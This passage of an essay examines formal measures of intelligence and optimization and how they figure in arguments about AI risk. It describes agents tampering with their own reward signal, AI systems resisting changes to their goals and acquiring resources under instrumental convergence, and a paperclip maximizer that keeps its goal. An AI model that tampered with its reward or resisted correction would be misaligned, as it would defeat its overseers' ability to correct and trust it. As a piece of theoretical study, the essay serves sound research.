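Hanson also asked, in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve otherwise unlikely goals. Someone who pays for a house gets an arrangement of bricks, pipes and wires that chance would almost never produce, even if she doesn't know how to build one.

Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power and would explain the difference in his next post. The difference is the efficiency clause, which matters here because rich people can achieve more but also spend more. Another commenter described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since a person can buy an iPhone that smart engineers designed instead of creating one herself.

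This is true of the iPhone, but it doesn't settle whose intelligence the result measures. If we count only the money and the few minutes the buyer spends in a shop, she appears to be an extremely efficient maker of phones. If we also count the engineers' years of work, we are measuring a large part of the economy rather than the buyer. Yudkowsky accepted this wider boundary for nuclear power plants. He said he spoke of "optimization processes" partly because a plant requires an economy and a history of science, as well as the crews who build it.

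A system can have an advantage that doesn't come from its intelligence. A reader of *Optimization* imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get itself out. That computer can affect the future much more, though both run the same software. If the energy counts as an input, the two can be equally intelligent, but if it counts as part of the machine, one machine is more powerful. The reader asked how much of the universe one has to include before the comparison has a unique answer. Dividing by the resources used doesn't settle this, and neither does a production function, because both require a boundary between the machine and its resources before inputs can be separated from outputs.

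### Goertzel's formula

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier defined intelligence, in words that Legg and Hutter quote, as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he combined a sum like theirs with a charge for resources. He called the result *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*. Leaving aside the time allowed for each goal, it is

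$$\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,Q} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\frac{\eta(Q)}{Q}\,V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}.$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, and $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment. $V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}$ measures how well the agent achieves the goal, and $\eta(Q)$ is the probability that it uses $Q$ units of computation in doing so. Legg and Hutter base their weights on simplicity, but Goertzel lets whoever uses the formula choose them. Someone interested in household robots could give most of the weight to kitchens and to the goals people have in them.

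This makes the dependence on a prior explicit and fills the gap in Yudkowsky's definition by requiring a weighted list of domains. But it still divides the value achieved by the computation used. If one agent achieves a value of 0.9 with 1,000 units of computation and another achieves 0.1 with 10 units, the first scores 0.0009 and the second 0.01. By this definition, the second agent is about eleven times as intelligent, although it nearly always fails.

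### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, also an AI researcher, counted built-in knowledge and training data as the resources. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He objected that Legg and Hutter's approach, like some others, measures skill, which developers can raise to almost any level by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. A high score may then reflect the developers' work instead of the system's ability to cope with something new.

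For one task and one course of training, the core of Chollet's formula is

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}.$$

$GD$, the generalization difficulty, measures how far the task goes beyond what the training covers. $P$ measures the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and $E$ measures the relevant information it received during training. The full measure averages this ratio over different courses of training and over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each skill by its value. Chollet defines the three quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so his measure is uncomputable too.

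Suppose a task has a generalization difficulty of 0.5. A look-up table that already contains the complete solution has a $P$ of 1 and needs no experience, so its ratio is 0.5. A learner that starts with a $P$ of 0.1 and reaches the same skill with an $E$ of 0.15 has a ratio of 2. Chollet's measure thus ranks the learner higher because the table contained the solution from the start, even if the table takes up little space. Legg and Hutter's formula rewards learning quickly during the test but deducts nothing for knowledge the agent already had.

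Chollet also created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognizing objects. After AI systems did well on the original puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in 2025.

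Chollet's formula leaves out computing time, memory and energy, although he noted that one could also measure efficiency in these terms. Two systems that start with the same knowledge and learn equally well from the same training get the same score, even if one uses a thousand times as much electricity. On this point he is closer to Legg and Hutter than to Yudkowsky.

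## What the definitions assume about agents and goals

Universal intelligence and optimization power both measure how well something achieves a goal, but neither gives a number until someone specifies the thing and its goal. A robot vacuum cleaner might count as an agent by itself or only together with the owner who empties it, and its goal might be a clean floor or a full dustbin. Some critics conclude that the measures presuppose the agency they are meant to measure. Their objection combines doubts about where an agent ends, where its goal comes from, and whether the thing is an optimizer at all. These doubts affect the two measures differently.

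### An agent outside its world

Legg and Hutter's formula calculates an agent's value from two separate objects, the agent's rule $\pi$ and the environment $\mu$. The two exchange signals, but nothing in $\mu$ can change $\pi$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. They compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating her.

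A real machine is part of the world it acts on. People can unplug or reprogram it, and heat can damage its memory. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that the traditional framework treats the agent as immortal and its resources as independent of its environment. They warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its memory or computer.

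The formula can represent some of these dangers. If a robot receives a reward of 0.01 for each room it cleans and falls down the stairs after ten rooms, the environment can give no further reward, which leaves the robot with a total of 0.1. But the formula can't represent a fall that erases half the robot's memory, because $\pi$ always receives the complete history.

AI alignment researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term *embedded agency* for agents built from the same parts as the world around them. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) summarizes two problems they found with the dualistic view. If an agent's thinking affects the world only through its explicit actions, it is difficult to design one that examines and improves its own thinking. An agent may also notice that physical laws determine its choices, and then struggle to make sense of what would happen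 if it chose differently.

### Putting the agent inside the environment

Orseau and Ring moved the agent into the environment in two steps. They first stored its code and memory there. In each cycle, the agent proposes the code to run next, and the environment determines which code actually runs. The agent could then predict that a programmer will update it, which AIXI can't do even in principle. At this stage, a separate computer with unlimited power still runs the code. In the second step, the environment runs the code too, so the agent gets only as much computation as the environment supplies.

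This gave Orseau and Ring a new measure. If $\pi_t$ now stands for the contents of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ for everything that part contained earlier, the value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1 over time. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length.

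One example uses a grid of cells, like the one in the mathematical game Life, where simple rules turn cells on and off. The agent starts as a square of cells with a particular pattern, its "heart", somewhere inside. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose 100 steps count equally, and there is an even chance that a glider will arrive at step 20. A program that stays still then has a value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. A program that dodges nine gliders out of ten has a value of 0.96.

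The equation contains no actions, observations or reward channel. Soon after the start, there may be no identifiable agent either. The heart can drift away from its original cells, and $\pi_t$ then just denotes whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates. Orseau and Ring welcomed this because it lets people ask where an agent ends and what it means for one to die. But the theory doesn't answer these questions, and someone still has to supply the utility function and the probabilities $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions is useful.

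An embedded agent's code is part of its environment, so the environment can also reward two programs differently even if they behave identically. For example, it can reward every program except one. In Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, two agents that always act alike get the same score.

Agents that reason about their own future versions face a further difficulty. *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on such agents. In one model based on formal logic, a naive approach lets an agent put off an important task forever. Roughly, the agent decides it can safely wait because its later self will do the task, and the later self reasons the same way.

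### Agents that predict their own actions

A less drastic approach keeps AIXI's actions and observations but has the agent predict both. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, *joint AIXI*, which assumes that the same rules generate its own actions and everything else it observes.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weights and have predicted the agent's observations equally well. The first says the agent goes left 90 percent of the time, and the second says 10 percent. The agent now goes left. AIXI's weights stay equal because it uses only observations and rewards as evidence, while joint AIXI now favours the first hypothesis by 9 to 1.

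Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on an extremely simple environment, in which the reward equals the agent's action, either 0 or 1. They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. The probability AIXI assigns to them can't fall below the environment's weight, which is 1/1,024 if the environment has a complexity of 10 bits.

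Rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities partly fixes the failure. Its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers may stop producing output. Rescaling makes them add up to 1, so 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, with this correction, joint AIXI eventually predicts any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Environments that involve chance remain an open problem. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequences of actions, which no program can generate.

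AIXI also can't consider a world that contains another AIXI, because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. MIRI researchers solved this problem with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. If a program is designed to do the opposite of whatever the device predicts, the device avoids a contradiction by answering at random. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, but its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computation.

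*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses such oracles in a theory of agents that predict whole "universes", each containing the agent and its surroundings. Its central example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent should defect, because defecting has a higher payoff whatever the copy does. If the agent instead expects the copy to match its choice with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $3q$ for cooperating and $5 - 4q$ for defecting. Cooperating is better if $q$ is more than 5/7, or about 71 percent.

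This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. *Causal decision theory* judges an action only by its effects, and recommends defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that Occam's razor supports the evidential view, because universes with similar agents are simpler. If an agent's program takes a million bits to describe, two copies take barely more than a million, while two unrelated agents might take two million.

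Universal intelligence also leaves out environments in which the opponent is always a copy of the agent. Legg and Hutter's environments stay the same whichever agent one tests in them, so they can contain a fixed opponent, or one that reacts to what the agent does, but not one that is replaced whenever the agent is.

Theories of self-prediction make the ideal agent's beliefs more realistic, but they still assume part of the boundary between agent and environment. Someone has to mark which symbols in the history are the agent's actions and which come from outside.

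### The charge of computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the separation of agent and environment also explains why AIXI's optimality depends on the reference machine. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it. He writes a program's performance as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the program, $f_2$ the interpreter and $f_3$ the world. A claim that $f_1$ alone is intelligent is subjective because its performance depends on $f_2$. He calls the mistake *computational dualism*, comparing software to Descartes's mind and hardware to the body.

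Bennett replaces the agent with a set of tasks, each consisting of inputs and correct outputs. These are expressed in a vocabulary that belongs to some part of the environment. The best policy is the "weakest" that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the least. If a machine has accepted 2, 4 and 8 and rejected 3 and 5, both "accepts even numbers" and "accepts even numbers below 100" fit, but the first is weaker. He cites proofs that choosing the weakest policy gives the best chance of success on new tasks.

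The proofs assume that every task is equally likely. Bennett defends this by arguing that unequal weights would imply that the environment favors some goals. But the list of tasks depends on the vocabulary, so weights that are equal in one vocabulary may be unequal in another, as with the lengths and volumes of cubes. He also accepts that the choice of which outputs count as correct is arbitrary. So although his theory avoids the boundary between software and hardware, someone still has to choose a goal, and the equal weights act as a prior.

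### Where the reward comes from

Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent without any goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. Their measure assumes that the agent's goal is reward. A chess master who loses on purpose to encourage a child gets a low value in an environment that rewards winning, although she did what she intended.

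Legg and Hutter argued that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, so something has to do the interpreting. In humans this happens internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. This suggested that reward might belong inside the agent, but an agent with complete control over its rewards could always give itself the maximum. Legg and Hutter admitted that their framework "would become meaningless" in that case, and compared this behavior to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interpreted the state of the environment and rewarded the agent accordingly, but for simplicity they left this system inside the environment.

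That doesn't keep the reward out of the agent's reach. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.5 for winning a game of chess and 1 for finding a switch that sets the reward directly. An agent that finds the switch gets a higher value than a grandmaster who ignores it. The designer would call this cheating, but it counts as success under the formula. According to MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Ring and Orseau showed in 2011 that some kinds of advanced agent would take control of their own inputs, much as rats do when scientists let them stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. A separate goal system would prevent this only if the agent couldn't interfere with it, which again assumes a secure boundary.

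### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Yudkowsky's measure has no reward channel, so an observer needs to know the optimizer's preference ordering before counting any bits. If the optimizer can't report its preferences, the observer has to infer them. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes treating this inference as a compression problem. Assuming a mind with certain preferences makes the observer's description of the world longer, and is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of what happens by more. Yudkowsky called the difference an "epistemic profit".

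Suppose a program wins 90 of 100 games. If we assume wins and losses are equally likely, recording the results takes 100 bits. If we assume the program is trying to win and succeeds 90 percent of the time, an efficient code needs about 47 bits. Stating the second assumption might take another 20 bits, for a net saving of 33. With nine wins in ten games, the results take about 5 bits instead of 10, which saves less than the 20 bits needed to state the assumption.

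The method prevents observers from inventing a preference to fit whatever happened. In the earlier example of thirty coin tosses, the hypothesis that a mind wanted the observed sequence saves 30 bits, but specifying that sequence takes 30 bits, and supposing a mind requires additional bits.

Without such a penalty, anything can look like a perfect optimizer. If a rock lies in one of a million equally likely places, and that place is assigned a utility of 1 and every other place 0, the rock has an optimization power of about 20 bits, the highest possible. Any other rock can get the same score if the utility of 1 is assigned to its own position instead. A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that having a utility function is an uninteresting property because everything has one.

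Another participant considered a ball that rolls into a large hole twice as often as a medium one and ten times as often as a small one. One could derive the ball's preferences from these frequencies, but the participant noted that using those preferences to measure its optimization power would be circular. If the baseline makes the three holes equally likely, the ball averages 1.17 bits, compared with 0.72 for pure chance. Any process that favours some outcomes over others would beat chance in this way.

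Universal intelligence is less vulnerable to this trick, because the rewards don't depend on which agent is in the environment. One environment rewards a rock for doing nothing, but another rewards movement. An environment that rewards one elaborate pattern of behaviour is usually complex and so has little weight. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore also penalizes complicated goals, though a reference machine deliberately chosen to make such environments simple can remove the penalty.

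Yudkowsky connected his test to the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess program is easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing the currents in its circuits. Yudkowsky also required that no better description make talk of optimization unnecessary. For example, saying that a coin wants to come up heads adds nothing to the description that it always does.

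The intentional stance is most useful when an observer can predict the result but not the intermediate steps. If roadworks close a street, a taxi driver may take any of several routes but will probably still reach the airport. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this makes the test depend on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans as we predict the moving parts of a machine, and would then not need to regard them as optimizers.

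### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan objected to this dependence in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). He worried that someone could train a neural network without realizing that the network itself had begun to optimize for something, and he wanted to detect this by reading the network's code before running it. A definition that applies only to systems with unpredictable workings fails here, because anyone with the code can calculate what the network will do.

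He also gave two counterexamples to the idea that a system optimizes for something if there would be much less of it without the system. The first is the lid of a water bottle. If the water had a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying in the bottle without the lid, the lid would appear to exert 10 bits of optimization power. Filan argued that the lid is just a rigid object, made by an optimizer that wanted the water to stay in. He conceded that Yudkowsky's full test gives the right answer here, since describing the lid's shape is simpler than supposing it has preferences.

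The second example is Filan's liver. It is complex, and without it he would die and earn nothing, so it makes his bank balance much higher. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is maximizing his bank balance. Filan preferred to say that it removes toxins and makes proteins, even though he thought this predicted its behaviour less precisely.

One commenter suggested requiring an optimizer to sense what it affects. A bottle cap would not qualify because it senses nothing, and a liver would not count as optimizing a bank balance because it senses blood, not bank balances. Another commenter claimed that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand them. This commenter argued that bubbles in boiling water grow, split and die much as bacteria do, but people don't treat bubbles as agents because they know how bubbles work. Filan replied that he could understand a simple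 optimization algorithm completely, down to the physics, and it would still seem to him to be optimizing.

Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the opposite error. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had imagined people who seem responsible for what they do, even though a hidden mechanism would have made them do it if they had not done it themselves. In a similar case, one robot tidies a room while a second waits to do the job if the first fails. The room would have become tidy without the first robot, so a baseline that removes only that robot gives it zero bits, even though it did all the tidying.

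Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one.

### Systems that recover from disturbances

A reader of Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with mechanical arms and a single goal, to stay on its bottle. It would resist all kinds of attempts to remove it, whereas an ordinary cap stays on only until someone unscrews it.

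Flint built a definition on this kind of persistence. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a large set of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it along the way. A team building a house is an optimizing system because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

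Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the estimate to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$. The first step moves the estimate to 1.004. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step moves it down to 2.916, and it eventually reaches about 1.414.

The basin is smaller than Flint describes, because it doesn't include every number the computer can store. If his code starts at 0, it stops immediately. If it starts at −1, it goes to −1.414, and if it starts at 100, it jumps to about −3,900 and then moves further away. The mistake doesn't undermine his definition, since he stresses that every basin has an edge.

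*The ground of optimization* treats the optimizer and the thing it changes as one system, so the definition needs no boundary between them. Flint uses *duality* to mean how clearly a system divides into these two parts. A system made up of a robot and the vase it is moving divides clearly, whereas no part of a growing tree optimizes the rest. Flint also considers how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive and whether a tiny change could give it a different target. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory could make it put the vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different place in a valley.

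Under this definition, a bottle with a lid isn't an optimizing system for holding water, because nothing puts the water back after a spill. A person who keeps earning money despite setbacks may be an optimizing system, but this doesn't make that person's liver the part that optimizes. The definition includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepts this as a weak case, and makes a stronger one by adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If nothing gets in the way, the result is the same, and equally improbable, with or without the robot. But if someone builds a barrier, only the robot can get the ball over it.

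Flint thus measures something that Yudkowsky's score for a single outcome omits. But Flint's targets have to be small compared with the basin, and their relative size depends on how one measures sets of states, so his definition also needs something like a baseline distribution. Filan wants to identify optimizers from their code, and Flint's definition doesn't allow that either, because it requires knowing how the system would respond to disturbances.

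### Scoring goal-directedness

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a formal measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, allowing for some mistakes, than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and knows where some cheese is. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of one half. If the mouse goes to the cheese 90 percent of the time, assuming that it wants cheese improves the prediction by about 0.53 bits per choice. The improvement is 1 bit if the mouse always goes to the cheese and 0 if it chooses at random.

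This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree and separates it from success, since a mouse could consistently aim for cheese and rarely reach it. But the score depends on which goals one considers. If the cheese is equally often on the left and the right, a mouse that always turns left scores 0 bits for the goal of reaching cheese and 1 bit for the goal of being on the left.

David Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that such choices are unavoidable. They consider properties that philosophers have regarded as essential to agency, such as having a boundary, being the source of one's actions and having a goal. They conclude that a system has each property only relative to a frame of reference, so any measurement of agency must specify one. For example, a thermostat with a fixed setting may have a goal in a frame that counts keeping a temperature as a goal, but not in one that requires the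 system to choose its own setting.

If Abel and colleagues are right, a measure is not defective merely because someone has to specify the agent and the goal. Motion is also relative to a frame of reference, yet people can measure a train's speed once they choose the ground as the frame.

### Rating agents and detecting them

Universal intelligence does not require its agents to have desires, make plans or be agents in any ordinary sense. A program that always outputs 0 qualifies, though it usually gets a low score. The definition does assume a fixed channel for actions and observations, and it takes reward to be the agent's goal. Engineers built this channel for a chess program or a robot in a simulator, so they know where it is. For a company, a market or an ant colony, an observer would have to decide what counts as an action, and different decisions could give different scores.

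Optimization power doesn't need a channel, but it depends heavily on the preference ordering. If two programs are both supposed to find short delivery routes, their users can supply the ordering and use the measure to compare the results without any theory of agency. The objection is much stronger if someone wants to use the bits to decide whether something is an optimizer, because the bottle cap and the liver can score highly while the robot with a backup scores zero. Yudkowsky's compression test reduces this problem, but then the test identifies the optimizer before anyone calculates its power.

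The objection therefore rules out using a high score alone as proof that a system is an agent. It doesn't refute either measure as a way of rating systems whose boundaries and goals people already know. *Defining optimization*, which describes a research programme, acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Filan's original problem was to find out from a network's code whether it has begun to pursue a goal of its own. Solving it requires such a definition, which neither measure supplies.

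## How the definitions are used in arguments about AI risk

People who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic usually make four claims about intelligence: one system can have more of it than another, it can go far above the human level, a highly intelligent system could want almost anything, and such a system could use its intelligence to become more intelligent. Their informal definitions of intelligence resemble the two formal ones. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls an entity intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The formulas support some of the four claims much better than others.

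### Ranking minds and finding room above humans

Given a choice of reference machine, universal intelligence places every agent on a single scale. Proponents of AI risk arguments don't need such a scale. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, treats intelligence as having many dimensions and counts an agent as becoming more intelligent if it improves on at least one without getting worse on any other.

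Suppose system A scores 5 in mathematics and 3 in persuasion, B scores 7 and 3, and C scores 9 and 2. B is more intelligent than A by Häggström's rule, however much persuasion counts compared with mathematics. The rule doesn't rank C against A or B. An AI that beat people at everything on the list would rank above them, however the abilities were weighted.

The list of domains has to be limited, because Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality implies that if it included every computable environment, any two agents that behave differently would each outperform the other in some environment. Bostrom's definition therefore depends on which domains people consider "of interest".

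Neither formula determines how far humans are from the highest possible intelligence. AIXI has the maximum universal intelligence, but nobody has calculated its score or a person's. If AIXI scored 0.6, the theory would allow a typical person to score 0.59 or 0.1. Even if the gap were small, an AI could still do much better than people in many environments, because complex environments count for very little in the score. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, so getting perfect results in a thousand such environments where people get nothing would add less than $10^{-298}$ to an AI's lead.

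We also can't work out from the definition of optimization power alone how far machines could surpass humans, because the answer depends on the task. People can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can score more bits at it than they do, but the best chess programs play far better than any person.

Some of the clearest evidence for the proponents' claim that there is room above human ability comes from critics of the idea of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. Writing a program that plays much better is no longer very hard. They use the example to show that humans are specialized, but it is also evidence of room above humans in chess. It doesn't show whether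 there is as much room in persuasion or scientific research.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

In 2012 Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the things it wants for their own sake. Optimization power is independent of goals by definition, because it takes any preference ordering as an input. An optimizer that achieves its favourite of eight equally likely outcomes has 3 bits of optimization power, and so does one with the opposite preferences that achieves its own favourite.

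The formula can score a mind with any preferences, but this is a property of the measure and doesn't show that every such mind is possible.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Universal intelligence doesn't fit this thesis neatly, because it assumes that the agent seeks reward. Suppose two environments each have a weight of 1/4, and one rewards making paperclips while the other rewards recycling them. An agent that seeks reward can earn 1 in both, which adds 0.5 to its score. An agent that only wants more paperclips earns 1 in the first and nothing in the second, which adds 0.25. Taken literally, the definition therefore rules out a very high score for agents with most fixed goals. Calling the paperclip maker equally intelligent requires separating its ability from its goal, and the formula provides no way to do that.

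Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a better argument for the thesis, by construction. Suppose a program can answer the factual question of how many paperclips would result from each possible action. Connecting it to a machine that carries out the action with the highest number would produce an agent that seeks paperclips. The better the program is at answering the question, the more powerful the agent. Changing the question to one about trees would produce an agent that seeks trees, with the rest of the machinery unchanged.

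This makes it plausible that such agents could exist, but doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. Cooper (2022) accuses proponents of conflating three claims. The first is that almost any motivation could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI won't necessarily be friendly. The second is that there is a substantial chance that it will be unfriendly. The third is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, which would make it extremely unlikely that AI shares human aims. Cooper considers the first claim trivially defensible, the second plausible and the third less plausible, but Yudkowsky's construction supports only the first.

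Yudkowsky also relies on two other theses. One is that human values have a high Kolmogorov complexity, so no short instruction such as "make humans happy" would capture them. If describing them took 1,000 more bits than describing a paperclip goal, random coin tosses would be about $2^{1000}$ times as likely to produce the paperclip goal as human values. Developers don't choose goals at random, though, so the danger depends on how reliably they can give a system the goal they intend. Yudkowsky thought this was possible in principle but difficult in practice.

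His other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that an agent will usually seek matter and energy and avoid changes to its goals, whatever its final goals are. An AI could therefore harm people without aiming to, by using resources they depend on.

Proponents also disagree here with Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and one of Goldfeder's co-authors. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, one reason he rejects warnings about superintelligence is that "it's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." Proponents agree that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate, as the orthogonality thesis implies. But they expect dominance to be useful for most goals, including goals that have nothing to do with it, and LeCun's remark doesn't address that argument.

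### One word for two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for existential risk from AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading. But the first is about *general intelligence*, the kind humans have but at a higher level, while the second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

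They then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both parts of the argument. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to question whether the counting was worthwhile. A machine with much more general intelligence should be able to do the same, so the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

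If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the doubtful premise is that AI would escape human control. Game-playing programs already have superhuman instrumental ability without endangering anyone. A chess program has no information about the world outside the board, and Müller and Cannon ask how it would begin to consider other environments. They still expect that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

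The formal definitions help with this objection because they separate two properties of the chess program, which does not reflect on its goal and works in only one environment. Legg and Hutter's measure is instrumental, since it concerns only goal achievement, but a high score requires success in many environments. AIXI does not evaluate whether reward is worth pursuing, yet it can learn about any computable environment, including one in which people argue about ethics. So a single notion of intelligence can be both instrumental and broad. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it shows only that this combination is coherent, not that anyone could build a dangerous machine of this kind.

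Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any aspect of it that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal and leaves open how often it would, but he expects it to change the goal only rarely. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals, and since its goal is still to make paperclips, it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would lead to a billion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it keeps its goal.

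There are exceptions, in which an AI would agree to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but will make and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer obeys because that leads to the most paperclips.

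Müller and Cannon also asked why a superintelligent Go player should be able to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that killing all humans is bad. Häggström answers that it can consider both ideas, but that intelligence also means rejecting false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing all humans is not bad when it doesn't change the number of wins. This reply assumes that "bad" has no meaning independent of the agent's goals. Häggström acknowledges that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, leaves part of the question unsettled.

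The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximizing AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the AI switched for that reason, its goal had always been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. This answer protects the thesis by treating any apparent change of final goal as evidence that the goal was different all along, so a real change could never be observed. But then the thesis can't be used to predict whether a real system that seems to have a particular goal will keep pursuing it. That depends on how its developers built and trained it, and on whether it has a stable final goal at all.

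### Intelligence that increases itself

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design one better still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Legg and Hutter's formula treats the agent as a fixed rule, so one could use it only to compare the scores of a machine and its successor.

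Yudkowsky compares an AI's self-improvement to the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The crucial number there was $k$, the average number of further neutrons each neutron led to. Suppose each unit of improvement in an AI makes $k$ further units possible. If $k$ is 0.5, an initial gain of 1 unit leads to gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If $k$ is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and after fifty rounds the gain per round is about 117 times the initial gain.

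The length of a round matters as much as $k$. In Chicago $k$ was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small fraction of neutrons that came out late. If the neutrons that came out immediately had been enough to give the same $k$, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories would be more like the slow reaction, and one that can improve by rewriting its own code would be more like the fast one.

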